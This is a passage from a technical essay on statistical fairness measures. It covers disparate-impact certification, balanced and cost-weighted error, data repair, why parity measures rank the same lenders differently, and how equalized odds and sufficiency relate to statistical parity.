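p₁ − p₀ ≥ p₀ / 4

1/2 − (p₁ − p₀) / 2 ≤ 1/2 − p₀ / 8

The left side of the last line is the balanced error of guessing the group from the decision. An impact ratio of 0.8 or less therefore means a balanced error of at most 1/2 − p₀/8. For any other tolerance τ, del Barrio and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2 − (p₀ / 2)(1/τ − 1).

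Table A is exactly on the boundary, with an impact ratio of 0.80 and a balanced error equal to the threshold of 0.45. The EEOC would pass this lender, but Feldman and colleagues define disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less in one place and below 0.8 in another, so their paper supports either answer. Table B's balanced error of 0.48 is below its threshold of 0.4975, as it should be for an impact ratio of 0.33.

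An auditor can apply the theorem by measuring the balanced error of the best guess from X. If that error is above the threshold, so is the balanced error of every decision rule that uses X, and none of those rules can have an impact ratio of 0.8 or less. Feldman and colleagues call this certifying the data.

### Why low selection rates weaken the certificate

The threshold depends on p₀, which varies from one decision rule to another. Combining the theorem with the formula for the lowest balanced error shows that a certificate covers only rules for which:

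p₀ > 4d

The certificate covers rules that select more than 20% of group 0 when d = 0.05, but only rules that select more than 80% when d = 0.20, as in the income example. It would cover the second lender, which approved 2% of group 0, only if d were below 0.005.

Feldman and colleagues estimate p₀ from the outcomes already in the data and conclude that no classifier on that data will have a disparate impact. This conclusion is too strong. Suppose 40% of group 0 had favourable outcomes in the past and d is 0.05. The lowest balanced error is 0.475, above the threshold of 0.45, so the data pass. But a lender could still use the same data to approve 6% of group 1 and 2% of group 0, as in Table B, because that gap of four percentage points is smaller than d.

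Menon and Williamson prove more generally that the balanced error can be arbitrarily close to one half, however low the impact ratio is. Their example is a classifier that selects nobody. Its balanced error is exactly one half, but its impact ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. A lender that makes only one loan, to someone in group 1, is a clearer example. If each group has 500 applicants, the lender's balanced error is 0.499 and its impact ratio is 0.

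A balanced error of 0.40 or less guarantees an impact ratio of 0.80 or less, because the ratio can't be more than twice the balanced error. When the balanced error is between 0.40 and 0.50, whether the ratio is above 0.80 depends on the selection rates.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that an employer could exploit this weakness by interviewing many people from the disfavoured group without hiring them, which would lower p₀. But this would usually make the disparity easier to detect, because it lowers the balanced error. Suppose an employer hires 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, as in Table A, then interviews another 500 people from group 0 and hires none of them. Its selection rate for group 0 falls to 20%, its impact ratio falls to 0.40, and the balanced error falls from 0.45 to 0.35. The balanced error approaches one half only if the employer also hires very few people from group 1.

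### An error rate that matches the impact ratio

Menon and Williamson avoid the dependence on p₀ by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. For an impact-ratio tolerance of τ, they set c = 1 / (1 + τ) and define a *cost-weighted error*:

cost-weighted error = (1 − c) · (1 − p₁) + c · p₀

The impact ratio is at least τ exactly when this error is at least 1 − c. This follows from adding τ · (1 − p₁) to both sides of p₀ ≥ τ · p₁ and dividing by 1 + τ. For the four-fifths rule, c is 5/9, so mistakes about group 0 are weighted by 5/9, mistakes about group 1 by 4/9, and the cut-off is 4/9, or about 0.444.

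The table includes the third lender from the discussion of ratios, which approved 98% of group 1 and 94% of group 0.

| | Impact ratio | Balanced error | Balanced-error threshold | Cost-weighted error (cut-off 0.444) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.444 |
| Table B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.4975 | 0.429 |
| Third lender | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.3825 | 0.531 |

The second and third lenders have the same balanced error but very different impact ratios. The cost-weighted error separates them with one cut-off for every lender. But its weights depend on the tolerance, so an auditor testing for a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.8 has to look for a new best guess. With the mean difference, the weights are always equal.

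For the symmetrized impact ratio, the cost-weighted error must also be no higher than c, which is 5/9 here. Reversing all the decisions in Table A gives an error of exactly 5/9, so the reversed lender is on the boundary too.

Menon and Williamson tested their result on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, with people over 25 as one group and younger people as the other. They trained models to predict the group, adding varying amounts of error to the training labels so that the predictions differed in quality. The cost-weighted error and the impact ratio always gave the same result on whether a model met the 0.8 tolerance. This was guaranteed because the two tests are algebraically equivalent when calculated from the same predictions for the same people, as they were here.

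The cost-weighted error also shows that a guarantee for every possible rule would be demanding. A rule that selects nobody has a cost-weighted error of 4/9, so the lowest possible error is at most 4/9. It equals 4/9 only if no combination of features is more than 1.25 times as common in group 1 as in group 0. Detailed records almost never meet this condition. If one applicant in group 1 has a unique job history, a rule that selects only people with that history has an impact ratio of 0. A practical certificate therefore needs a minimum selection rate.

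### The certification experiments

To certify a dataset, Feldman and colleagues train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict group membership from the other features. They weight the training records so that each group counts equally, then compare the classifier's balanced error with the threshold.

They tested the approach on three datasets. One had 118 firefighters' results on the promotion exams at issue in the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), divided into white and non-white candidates. The others were German Credit, again divided at age 25, and the Adult census data, with 48,842 people divided by sex. They used the original version of each dataset and 20 versions altered to make group harder to predict. On each version, they used three types of classifier to predict people's group and the outcome of interest, such as whether someone had a high income.

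When the balanced error was above the threshold, the impact ratio of the predicted outcomes was almost always above 0.8. The few exceptions were very close to the line, and Feldman and colleagues attribute them to error in the estimate of p₀. Many predictions on datasets that failed certification also had acceptable impact ratios. This is consistent with the theorem, because failing certification means only that some rule could produce a disparity.

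This is a much weaker test than the certificate's wording requires, because a certificate is supposed to cover any rule that someone might apply to the data, including one designed to favour a group. The experiments used only three ordinary classifiers, all trained to predict the recorded outcome. The firefighter results are also imprecise, because the researchers kept only a third of the records, about 39 people, for testing.

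### How a weak guesser affects the result

An auditor who successfully guesses group membership from the data has good evidence that the data reveal it, but a failed guess may only mean that the guessing method was poor, as with estimates of mutual information. If the auditor's guesses have a balanced error of 0.48, using them as decisions would produce a gap of four percentage points between the groups. A better method might find a decision rule with a gap of 20 points.

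Feldman and colleagues' results on the Adult data seem to include such a failure. For several altered versions of the data, naive Bayes predicted people's sex no better than chance, with a balanced error of 0.50, yet the impact ratio of the income predictions still varied between versions. They explain that balanced error can't exceed one half, so it could not rise further as fairness improved. But if sex had been unpredictable, every rule would have had equal selection rates for men and women, and the impact ratio would already have been 1. Unless the variation was sampling error, the income predictions contained information about sex that naive Bayes had failed to detect.

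They note that a better classifier is a more sensitive detector, and they see this as an advantage because the progress that lets software pick up subtle proxies for group membership also helps auditors find them. This works only if the auditor's classifier is at least as good as the employer's software.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) shows that the largest possible disparity is at least as big as the one an auditor finds, and exceeds it by no more than an amount that depends on how accurately the auditor has estimated each group's distribution of features. That amount shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people.

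*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) uses mutual information instead. If a processed version of people's data has little mutual information with group membership, every model that uses only that version must have a small mean difference. This removes the need to search for the worst model but still requires estimating the mutual information.

### Repairing the data

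When a dataset fails certification, Feldman and colleagues propose changing the features until they no longer reveal group membership. Their method keeps each person's rank within their own group but replaces the value with the median of the groups' values at that rank, which makes the groups' distributions identical. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625.

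This works for one feature, but Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which can leave differences between groups in how the features combine. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has large savings. In group 1 the same people have both, while in group 0 nobody has both. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. Yet a rule that requires both would select half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Del Barrio and colleagues extend the method to repair all the features jointly.

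Full repair can also remove information that is useful for prediction. Feldman and colleagues therefore allow partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way to the median. They measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error for predicting the recorded outcome, so 50% is chance. Repair raised the impact ratio from below 0.8 to above it in all three datasets. On the Adult data, full repair reduced usefulness only from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, usefulness fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired data could not help predict who was a good borrower. Repairing the Adult data for both sex and race reduced usefulness about as much as repairing for whichever one reduced it more alone.

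They also report better accuracy than three earlier methods, including Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover, at any given level of fairness on these two datasets. The repair doesn't explain all of this advantage, because even without it, their version of logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier comparison.

AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, now includes the method as "Disparate Impact Remover". *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work which found that the Adult and German Credit datasets are unsuitable for comparing methods of this kind, so the figures above may be a poor guide to how repair performs elsewhere.

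Repair may also create a legal problem, because it adjusts people's scores according to their group. In *Ricci*, a city discarded the results of its promotion exams because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court held that doing so itself discriminated against the candidates who had done well. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any repair has to deal with this circularity.

Menon and Williamson leave the data alone and use the guess to adjust the decisions. They train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group. For a limit on the mean difference, they prove that the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes from selecting a person when:

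Pr[Y = 1 | X] > c + λ · (Pr[S = 1 | X] − Pr[S = 1])

Here c is the ordinary cut-off and λ sets the weight given to fairness. The cut-off is higher for people whose features are typical of group 1 and lower for people whose features are typical of group 0. The developer can change λ without retraining either model. On the German Credit dataset, this approach was generally competitive with an existing method and made fewer errors when the fairness requirement was strict.

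They also show that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly when X reveals little about group membership, or when different features predict the outcome and the group. This may be why full repair reduced accuracy so much more on German Credit than on the Adult data, though Feldman and colleagues say only that they suspect the difference is inherent in the datasets.

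## Why do measures of the same criterion rank systems differently?

Every sound measure of departure from statistical parity has a fixed value when selection rates are equal, but the criterion doesn't determine how much that value should change as the rates diverge. Some measures use the difference between the rates in percentage points, some use the ratio of the groups' chances of selection, and some also depend on the sizes of the groups. Two systems that both violate parity can therefore swap ranks when an analyst switches measures, as the two lenders do.

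| Measure | Value at parity | Table A | Table B | Further from parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | A |
| Balanced error | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | A |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 | A |
| Phi-squared | 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0104 | B, by 3% |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.0054 | B, by 8% |
| Normalized mutual information | 0 | 0.0073 | 0.016 | B |
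| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | B |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | B |
| Normalized difference | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | B |

We can plot each lender as a point on a square, with group 0's selection rate on the horizontal axis and group 1's on the vertical. Lenders at parity lie on the diagonal. For any measure, we can draw lines through the lenders that get the same value. For the mean difference, these lines run parallel to the diagonal. For the impact ratio, they fan out from the corner where nobody gets a loan. Both sets include the diagonal, but away from it their lines cross, so the two measures can rank the same pair of lenders differently.

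For some pairs of lenders, all the measures give the same ranking. Suppose a lender with the same applicant numbers as Table A approved 55% of group 1 and 38% of group 0. Group 1's rate is above Table A's 50% and group 0's is below Table A's 40%, so this lender is further from parity by all nine measures. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Tables A and B, because both of Table B's rates are far below both of Table A's.

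*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a training method based on significance tests. The test statistic and training objective are the same whether parity is stated as a difference of zero or a ratio of one, because the two are the same hypothesis. The choice changes only the reported size of a violation.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The rankings reverse mainly because the mean difference is absolute and the impact ratio is relative. If the first lender halved both selection rates, to 25% and 20%, its mean difference would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, but its impact ratio would still be 0.80.

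*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios because an absolute gap does not account for the baseline, and so penalizes disparities too little when the outcome is rare. The paper adds that many regulatory standards use ratios, and that epidemiologists measure disproportionate harm with the same ratio, which they call relative risk.

The argument is persuasive for someone comparing two applicants' chances, but less so for someone counting lost loans, because group 0 lost more loans to the first lender's gap. It also requires first choosing whether to compare approvals or refusals, because a ratio of refusal rates would make Table B's disparity look negligible.

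To see how much the measures disagree, suppose the second lender keeps its 30 loans to group 1 and raises its loans to group 0 from the current 10. It would match the first lender's phi-squared between 10 and 11 loans, its odds ratio at about 20 and its impact ratio at 24. It could never match the first lender's mean difference, because even with no loans to group 0 the gap would be only six points.

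### The overall selection rate and normalization

Phi-squared and mutual information fall between the two kinds of measure because they depend on the overall selection rate as well as the gap. With groups of equal size, selection rates of 52% and 48% give a phi-squared of 0.0016, less than a sixth of Table B's value for the same four-point gap. The near-tie between the two lenders is a coincidence of their particular numbers.

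Normalization can separate two systems whose raw values are nearly equal. At the first lender's overall selection rate, the largest possible phi-squared is 0.82, and the actual value is about 1% of that. At the second lender's rate, the maximum is 0.042, and the actual value is 25% of it. Reporting phi-squared as a share of its maximum would therefore make the second lender appear 20 times as far from parity, although the raw values differ by 3%.

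The normalized difference is more closely related to the impact ratio than its name suggests. Let q be group 1's share of applicants and r the impact ratio. If the overall selection rate is no higher than q, then:

normalized difference = q(1 − r) / (q + (1 − q)r)

For Table B, q is 0.5 and r is one third, which gives a normalized difference of 0.50. With group sizes fixed, a lower impact ratio means a higher normalized difference, so the two measures rank systems identically. But when the overall selection rate is above q, the normalized difference depends on the ratio of rejection rates instead. It is therefore also 0.50 for the third lender, which rejected 2% of group 1 and 6% of group 0, even though that lender's impact ratio was 0.96.

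### Group size

Suppose the first lender still approves 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, but only 50 of its 1,000 applicants are in group 0.

| Measure | Group 0 is 500 of 1,000 | Group 0 is 50 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Odds ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Balanced error | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Normalized difference | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Phi-squared | 0.0101 | 0.0019 |
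| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0051 | 0.0010 |
| Mutual information / entropy of group | 0.0073 | 0.0048 |

The first four measures use only the two selection rates, so they don't change. Phi-squared falls because it includes the product of the groups' shares, which drops from 0.25 to 0.0475. Mutual information also falls, because when 95% of applicants belong to group 1, there is little uncertainty about group membership for a decision to reduce. Dividing mutual information by the entropy of group membership offsets part of this fall.

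The normalized difference rises because the largest possible gap is now smaller. If all 495 loans went to group 1, its selection rate would be 52%. With equal groups and 450 loans, that rate would be 90%.

A tolerance on phi-squared would therefore protect small groups less than large ones. If 5% of applicants were in group 0, a lender could approve 50% of group 1 and only about 27% of group 0 before phi-squared reached 0.0101, the value in Table A.

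*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) identifies the same problem when measuring how much a fairness correction changes a model's predictions. The overall share of changed predictions can be small even if many predictions for a minority group change, so the paper counts changes separately in each group.

### Sample size and estimation

Chi-squared is the only measure discussed so far that grows with the number of cases when all the shares stay the same. But sample size affects how precisely an analyst can estimate any of them, and the size of the smaller group has the most effect. In Table A, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. With only 50 people in group 0, it would run from about −4 to 24 points, so a ranking based on such a gap could easily reverse with new applicants.

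The mathematical bounds in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* include the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. This term is about five times as large for groups of 50 and 950 people as for two groups of 500.

Continuous scores add another source of disagreement, because analysts have to estimate how strongly score and group are related using a model that predicts group from score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) used several types of classifier to estimate the same measure of independence on 40 datasets, then compared how they ranked the datasets. The rankings agreed closely when the two groups' scores overlapped a lot, and less well as the overlap shrank. Two auditors using the same measure can therefore disagree if they use different classifiers, most likely when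 the groups' scores differ most.

### Relations between the measures

Although the measures rank systems differently, some mathematical relations hold between them. Mutual information in nats is about half the chi-squared divergence D, which is phi-squared in a two-by-two table, when decisions are nearly independent of group. To see why, write each cell's actual share as its expected share multiplied by 1 + e. Mutual information then adds up the expected shares multiplied by (1 + e) ln(1 + e), which is about e + e²/2 when e is small. The terms in e cancel, because the actual and expected shares both add up to 1. The rest is half of D:

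I(Ŷ; S) ≈ D / 2

For Table A, half of phi-squared is 0.00505 and mutual information is 0.00506. The approximation is slightly worse for Table B (0.0052 against 0.0054), where the loan counts differ from the expected counts by 50%.

There is also an upper limit that holds at any distance from independence:

I(Ŷ; S) ≤ ln(1 + D)

Mutual information is the average, over people, of the logarithm of actual share divided by expected share. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of that ratio is 1 + D, so mutual information is at most ln(1 + D). For Table A this limit is 0.0100, about twice the actual value. With two equal groups, mutual information reaches the limit if everyone in one group gets a loan and nobody in the other does, in which case D is 1 and mutual information is ln 2.

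Phi-squared also limits the mean difference, which can't exceed φ, the square root of phi-squared, when the groups are the same size. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn chose the chi-squared divergence as their training penalty partly because it is an upper bound on several other measures. A model with a very low chi-squared divergence must therefore also do well on those measures.

However, an upper bound doesn't determine rankings. φ is about 0.10 for both lenders, but the mean difference is close to the upper bound in Table A and less than half of it in Table B. The impact ratio has no such bound. For example, the lender that makes only one loan has a φ² of just 0.001.

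### Žliobaitė's simulations

Žliobaitė compared measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. To create 30% discrimination, for example, the simulation took a random 30% of the people and reassigned their groups so that the highest scores in that subset went to the favoured group. It then gave favourable decisions to the highest scorers overall. Žliobaitė varied the share of people in the disfavoured group and the share of favourable decisions, and averaged 100 runs for each setting.

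The normalized difference matched the intended level of discrimination best. The mean difference and mutual information depended heavily on the relative sizes of the groups and the share of favourable decisions. When 90% of people were in the disfavoured group and 90% of decisions were favourable, both were close to zero even at nearly full discrimination. Mutual information also understated moderate levels of discrimination. The impact ratio and odds ratio were very sensitive to imbalance, and all the ratios rose quickly when favourable decisions were rare.

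Žliobaitė therefore recommends the normalized difference, or the mean difference if groups and decisions are roughly balanced, and advises against mutual information and ratios.

These results depend on how the simulation defines discrimination. In the reassigned subset, the gap between the groups is the largest possible at the overall selection rate. In the remaining data there is no gap on average. The expected gap is therefore the intended level of discrimination multiplied by the largest possible gap. The normalized difference divides by the largest possible gap and so recovers the intended level, which means the simulation's design ensured that this measure would perform best.

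The extreme cases look different when expressed as selection rates. When 90% of people belong to the disfavoured group and 90% of outcomes are favourable, full discrimination means that 100% of the favoured group and 89% of the disfavoured group succeed. The mean difference of 0.11 accurately describes that gap. With the same group sizes but only 10% favourable outcomes, a discrimination level of 10% produces selection rates of about 19% and 9%. Members of the favoured group are then about twice as likely to succeed, though Žliobaitė would count a high ratio here as an exaggeration.

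A stronger objection is that ratios are asymmetric. Table A's impact ratio is 0.80, and reversing the groups gives 1.25, which is further from 1. Taking logarithms solves this, since the results, −0.22 and +0.22, are equally far from 0. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports violations as the logarithm of the ratio.

### Comparisons on real data

In practice, the ratio and the difference often agree. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared four fairness methods and several ordinary classifiers on five datasets: Adult, German Credit, the firefighter exams from *Ricci*, and two sets of rearrest records. The study ran each method on ten random splits of each dataset, using two-thirds of the records for training.

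The measures fell into two main clusters. The impact ratio and the mean difference correlated closely with each other, and so did measures based on each group's error rates. Friedler and colleagues therefore advise against inventing more measures and suggest using either the ratio or the difference, together with error rates, as "a good minimal working set".

This is consistent with the reversal of Tables A and B, because they calculated the correlations separately for each combination of dataset and algorithm. Within each combination, the groups' shares hardly changed and the overall selection rate probably didn't vary much either. Under those conditions, a larger difference usually means a worse ratio. The two measures can disagree when a method changes the selection rate, as the prejudice remover did on the Adult data.

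Friedler and colleagues also found that fairness results varied surprisingly widely between random splits of the same data. On the Adult data, one method offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but its impact ratio varied so much that they considered it a less attractive choice. A ranking based on one split may therefore depend as much on the split as on the measure.

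In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) studied imbalance without relying on a particular dataset. They generated all 553,270,671 ways of dividing 56 people by group, actual outcome and prediction. For each, they calculated the difference between groups on six criteria, including statistical parity and equality of opportunity.

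The statistical parity difference was among the most stable measures. It kept a wide range of possible values at every balance of groups and outcomes, and its chance of a perfect score stayed almost constant. The equal opportunity difference had few possible values when few people had a positive outcome, which made a perfect score more likely by chance.

They then tested six types of classifier on subsets of the Adult data, each with about 1,100 people. They varied the share of people with high incomes from 1% to 99% while keeping the sexes balanced, and then did the reverse. Statistical parity again gave some of the most stable results as the share of high incomes changed, and varying the balance of the sexes had little effect on any of the measures.

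The exhaustive part of the study treats every table as equally likely, although real classifiers rarely produce most of them. With only 56 people, it also exaggerates how often perfect scores occur. The study compares only one kind of measure across six criteria, so it shows that the mean difference is robust but doesn't test whether the mean difference agrees with phi-squared or mutual information.

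*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared rankings of models by fairness between groups with rankings by fairness between individual users. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other, and treated rankings with τ above 0.9 as equivalent. No measure of individual fairness was consistently equivalent to any measure of group fairness. The most consistent agreement, with τ between 0.71 and 0.79, was between measures that both divide by an average score. The study suggests that this shared normalization may explain the agreement. A τ of 0.75 still means that the two measures order about one pair of models in eight differently.

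Reports of disagreement between measures also need checking. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes a "Fairness Disagreement Index", on which 0 means perfect agreement, and reports values of 1.10 to 1.14 for a face recognition model. However, Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by a demographic attribute.

More seriously, the index may be high only because higher accuracy is better while a higher error rate is worse. In the paper's example results, the four groups come in the same order, from best to worst, on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Yet the formula as written gives about 0.91 for these figures. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate reduces this to about 0.02, which indicates almost perfect agreement between the measures.

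### The pull towards the majority group

None of these measures specifies what selection rate the groups should share when a model is trained to meet statistical parity. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) shows that the most accurate such model tends to give every group the majority's rate.

Suppose 800 people belong to a majority in which 50% have a positive outcome, and 200 belong to a minority in which 40% do. A model that could predict every outcome perfectly must give both groups the same rate of positive predictions. A rate of 50% requires at least 20 errors, all in the minority, while a rate of 40% requires at least 80, all in the majority. Lowering the rate from 50% toward 40% adds four errors in the majority for each one it removes in the minority, so a rate of 50% allows the fewest errors.

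Lei and colleagues prove a more general version. Let the majority's share be 1/2 + δ, and let ε be the limit on the violation, which for two groups and yes-or-no decisions is twice the mean difference. If the features and group fully determine the outcome, then under the most accurate model every group's selection rate is within this distance of the majority's base rate:

(1/2 + 1/(4δ)) · ε

If the mean difference is at most 0.02, the distance is at most about five percentage points with an 80% majority. With a 51% majority, the limit is 102 points, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 100 points.

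The results proved for mutual information, the chi-squared divergence and maximal correlation are weaker. They limit only the average distance across the population, so a small minority could be much further from the majority's rate. This suggests the pull could be weaker with such penalties, but doesn't prove it.

It was just as visible in the experiments. Lei and colleagues selected records so that 80% of people belonged to one group, then trained models with no fairness penalty, with a penalty on the gap in selection rates, and with a penalty on maximal correlation. The table gives the share of each group with a negative prediction, meaning no rearrest on COMPAS and a low income on Adult.

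| Data and penalty | Majority, before | Majority, after | Minority, before | Minority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gap in rates | 46.0% | 46.3% | 74.7% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, maximal correlation | 47.0% | 48.1% | 74.5% | 50.2% |
| Adult, gap in rates | 74.0% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 77.3% |
| Adult, maximal correlation | 67.5% | 67.9% | 88.1% | 69.8% |

The majority's rate changed by about one percentage point or less in every row, while the minority's changed by 15 to 26 points. Whether this helps the minority depends on what is being predicted. On Adult, the penalty on the gap raised the share of women predicted to have a high income from 7.7% to 22.7%. On COMPAS, where white defendants were the minority in the selected records, it raised the share of white defendants predicted to be rearrested from 25% to 51%.

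A mutual information penalty had a more extreme effect on a model that classified celebrities as male or female. Most of the photographs showed people with blond hair. After training with the penalty, the model classified 98.8% of people without blond hair as female, up from 57.3%, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Switching to another measure of parity wouldn't remove this pull, because it exists even at exact parity, where all the measures agree. It comes from the accuracy term, which counts every person equally and so gives the larger group more weight. Lei and colleagues change that term by training the model against the least favourable mix of groups within a set distance of the actual one. Combined with the penalty on the gap, this moved the shared negative rate on COMPAS to about 62%, between the two groups' original rates, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

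The pull can also discourage organizations from training a model together. In a simulation with four participants, one had mostly women's records and the other three had mostly men's. For the participant with mostly women's records, a jointly trained fair model was 74.8% accurate, while a fair model it trained alone could have reached 79.0%. The remedy raised the joint model's accuracy for that participant to 79.3%.

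Fairness penalties can cause majority bias, but so can standard training without them. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that such training can favour the majority by producing models that neglect features specific to the minority.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The four counts in a table such as Table A are the most useful thing for an audit to publish, since anyone can calculate every measure discussed here from them. If the audit also needs a pass mark, the auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates models in eight domains using two common conventions, a difference below 0.1 and a ratio of at least 0.8. Table A narrowly misses the first and just meets the second, while Table B easily meets the first and fails the second, so a company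 free to choose the measure afterwards could pass with either table.

The auditor also has to state which outcome is favourable. In that evaluation, a ratio below 0.8 is bad for a minority when the model predicts who will pass the bar exam, but a ratio above 1 is bad when it predicts loan default. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that group measures describe whole populations, so choosing a different one will not identify the decisions responsible for a gap.

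The chi-squared divergence is well suited to use as a training penalty because it changes smoothly with the model and developers can estimate it from small batches. But a lower penalty doesn't guarantee a better impact ratio. If the first lender cut its selection rates from 50% and 40% to 6% and 2.5%, phi-squared would fall from 0.0101 to 0.0075 and mutual information from 0.0051 to 0.0039, but the impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.42. Developers should therefore check each group's selection rate after training.

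When comparing how a system treats several minorities of different sizes, the mean difference and impact ratio are better than phi-squared or mutual information, because group size doesn't affect them. But they require a separate calculation for each pair of groups. Žliobaitė, after talking to legal experts, recommends reporting the worst result, so that results for large groups don't hide a small group's disadvantage. With many small groups, however, the worst result may be due to chance.

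Bian and You (2025) reviewed 20 fairness measures in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* and found that most, including the difference and the ratio, need extra design work to handle more than one sensitive characteristic, such as sex and race together.

Legal proof usually requires one number for the size of a disparity and another for the strength of the evidence. The first lender's impact ratio is 0.80 whether group 0 has 500 applicants or 50, but chi-squared falls from 10.10 to 1.90, below the usual 3.84 threshold for significance. A plaintiff from the smaller group would have much weaker statistical evidence that the same disparity wasn't due to chance.

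## Why can so many measures be discussed through a few criteria?

Every sound measure of departure from statistical parity takes its fair value under the same condition, Ŷ ⫫ S, so whatever follows from that condition holds whichever measure an analyst uses. Kamishima relies on this in his 2023 paper, where he simplifies his discussion of the many proposed measures by focusing on criteria. Parity and two related conditions, equalized odds and sufficiency, cover most published definitions that compare groups, and moral arguments about fairness are usually about these conditions too. The approach works less well for definitions based on causes or on similarity between people.

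### The argument for working with criteria

Suppose a lender approves the same share of people in two groups, so its decisions satisfy statistical parity. It then offers a credit card to a random 30% of the people who got loans and a random 10% of those who didn't. Members of the two groups have the same chance of a card offer, so the offers satisfy parity too.

This proof uses only Ŷ ⫫ S. It applies to a lender with a mean difference of 0, an impact ratio of 1 or mutual information of 0, since each of these values guarantees that condition. Without the shared condition, each measure would need a separate proof.

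Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) similarly argue, in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that if a score is independent of group membership, so is any decision that applies one cut-off to everybody. Using a separate cut-off for each group can break this independence.

The shortcut works only if the system meets the condition exactly. If the lender's selection rates are four percentage points apart, the proof doesn't apply, and the gap in card offers depends on the gap in loans.

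### Equalized odds and sufficiency

*Equalized odds*, also called separation, is the criterion that decisions are independent of group among people with the same actual outcome. *Sufficiency* is the criterion that outcomes are independent of group among people who got the same decision. The vertical bar means "given":

Equalized odds: Ŷ ⫫ S | Y

Sufficiency: Y ⫫ S | Ŷ

For a lender, equalized odds means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so do people who would default. Sufficiency means that borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups, and that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in both groups.

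To check either criterion for Table A, we need to know what every applicant would have done with a loan. Suppose the outcomes were these:

| Table A with outcomes | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 210 | 40 | 90 | 160 |
| Group 0 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

In both groups, the lender approved 70% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so it satisfies equalized odds. It still violates parity, because 60% of group 1 would repay and only 40% of group 0 would. It also violates sufficiency. Among the people it approved, 84% in group 1 and 70% in group 0 would repay. Among those it refused, 36% in group 1 and 20% in group 0 would repay.

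A measure of dependence can serve all three criteria. For equalized odds, the analyst calculates it separately for people who would repay and people who would default, then averages the two results, weighting each by the number of people it covers. For sufficiency, the analyst measures the dependence between outcome and group separately for approved and refused applicants.

| Criterion | Compared among | Gap in rates | Mutual information (nats) |
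|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone | 10 points | 0.0051 |
| Equalized odds | Repayers; defaulters | 0; 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | Approved; refused | 14 points; 16 points | 0.0151 |

Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, explain the criteria as one comparison between groups, made on different parts of the population. They think this is easier to interpret morally than a statement about independence. For sufficiency, the comparison must use repayment rates instead of approval rates, because the approval rate among approved applicants is always 100%.

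A well-known dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was about fairness criteria. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica objected that the score's false positive rate differed between racial groups, which violates equalized odds. The developer replied that the score satisfied sufficiency. The two criteria usually conflict when base rates differ, so a better measure of either one would not have settled the dispute.

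### Sorting the published definitions

Barocas and colleagues list 19 definitions, published between 1966 and 2017, and match each one to the closest of the three criteria. Five are closest to parity, nine to equalized odds and five to sufficiency. They label eight definitions as equivalent to the criterion they match and the rest as relaxations of it.

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, collected 20 definitions without sorting them in this way. Their catalogue is a good test, because they chose definitions for prominence and not for fitting the scheme. Eleven of them fit, if we allow for parity among people who share some legitimate features:

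| Condition | Definitions in the catalogue |
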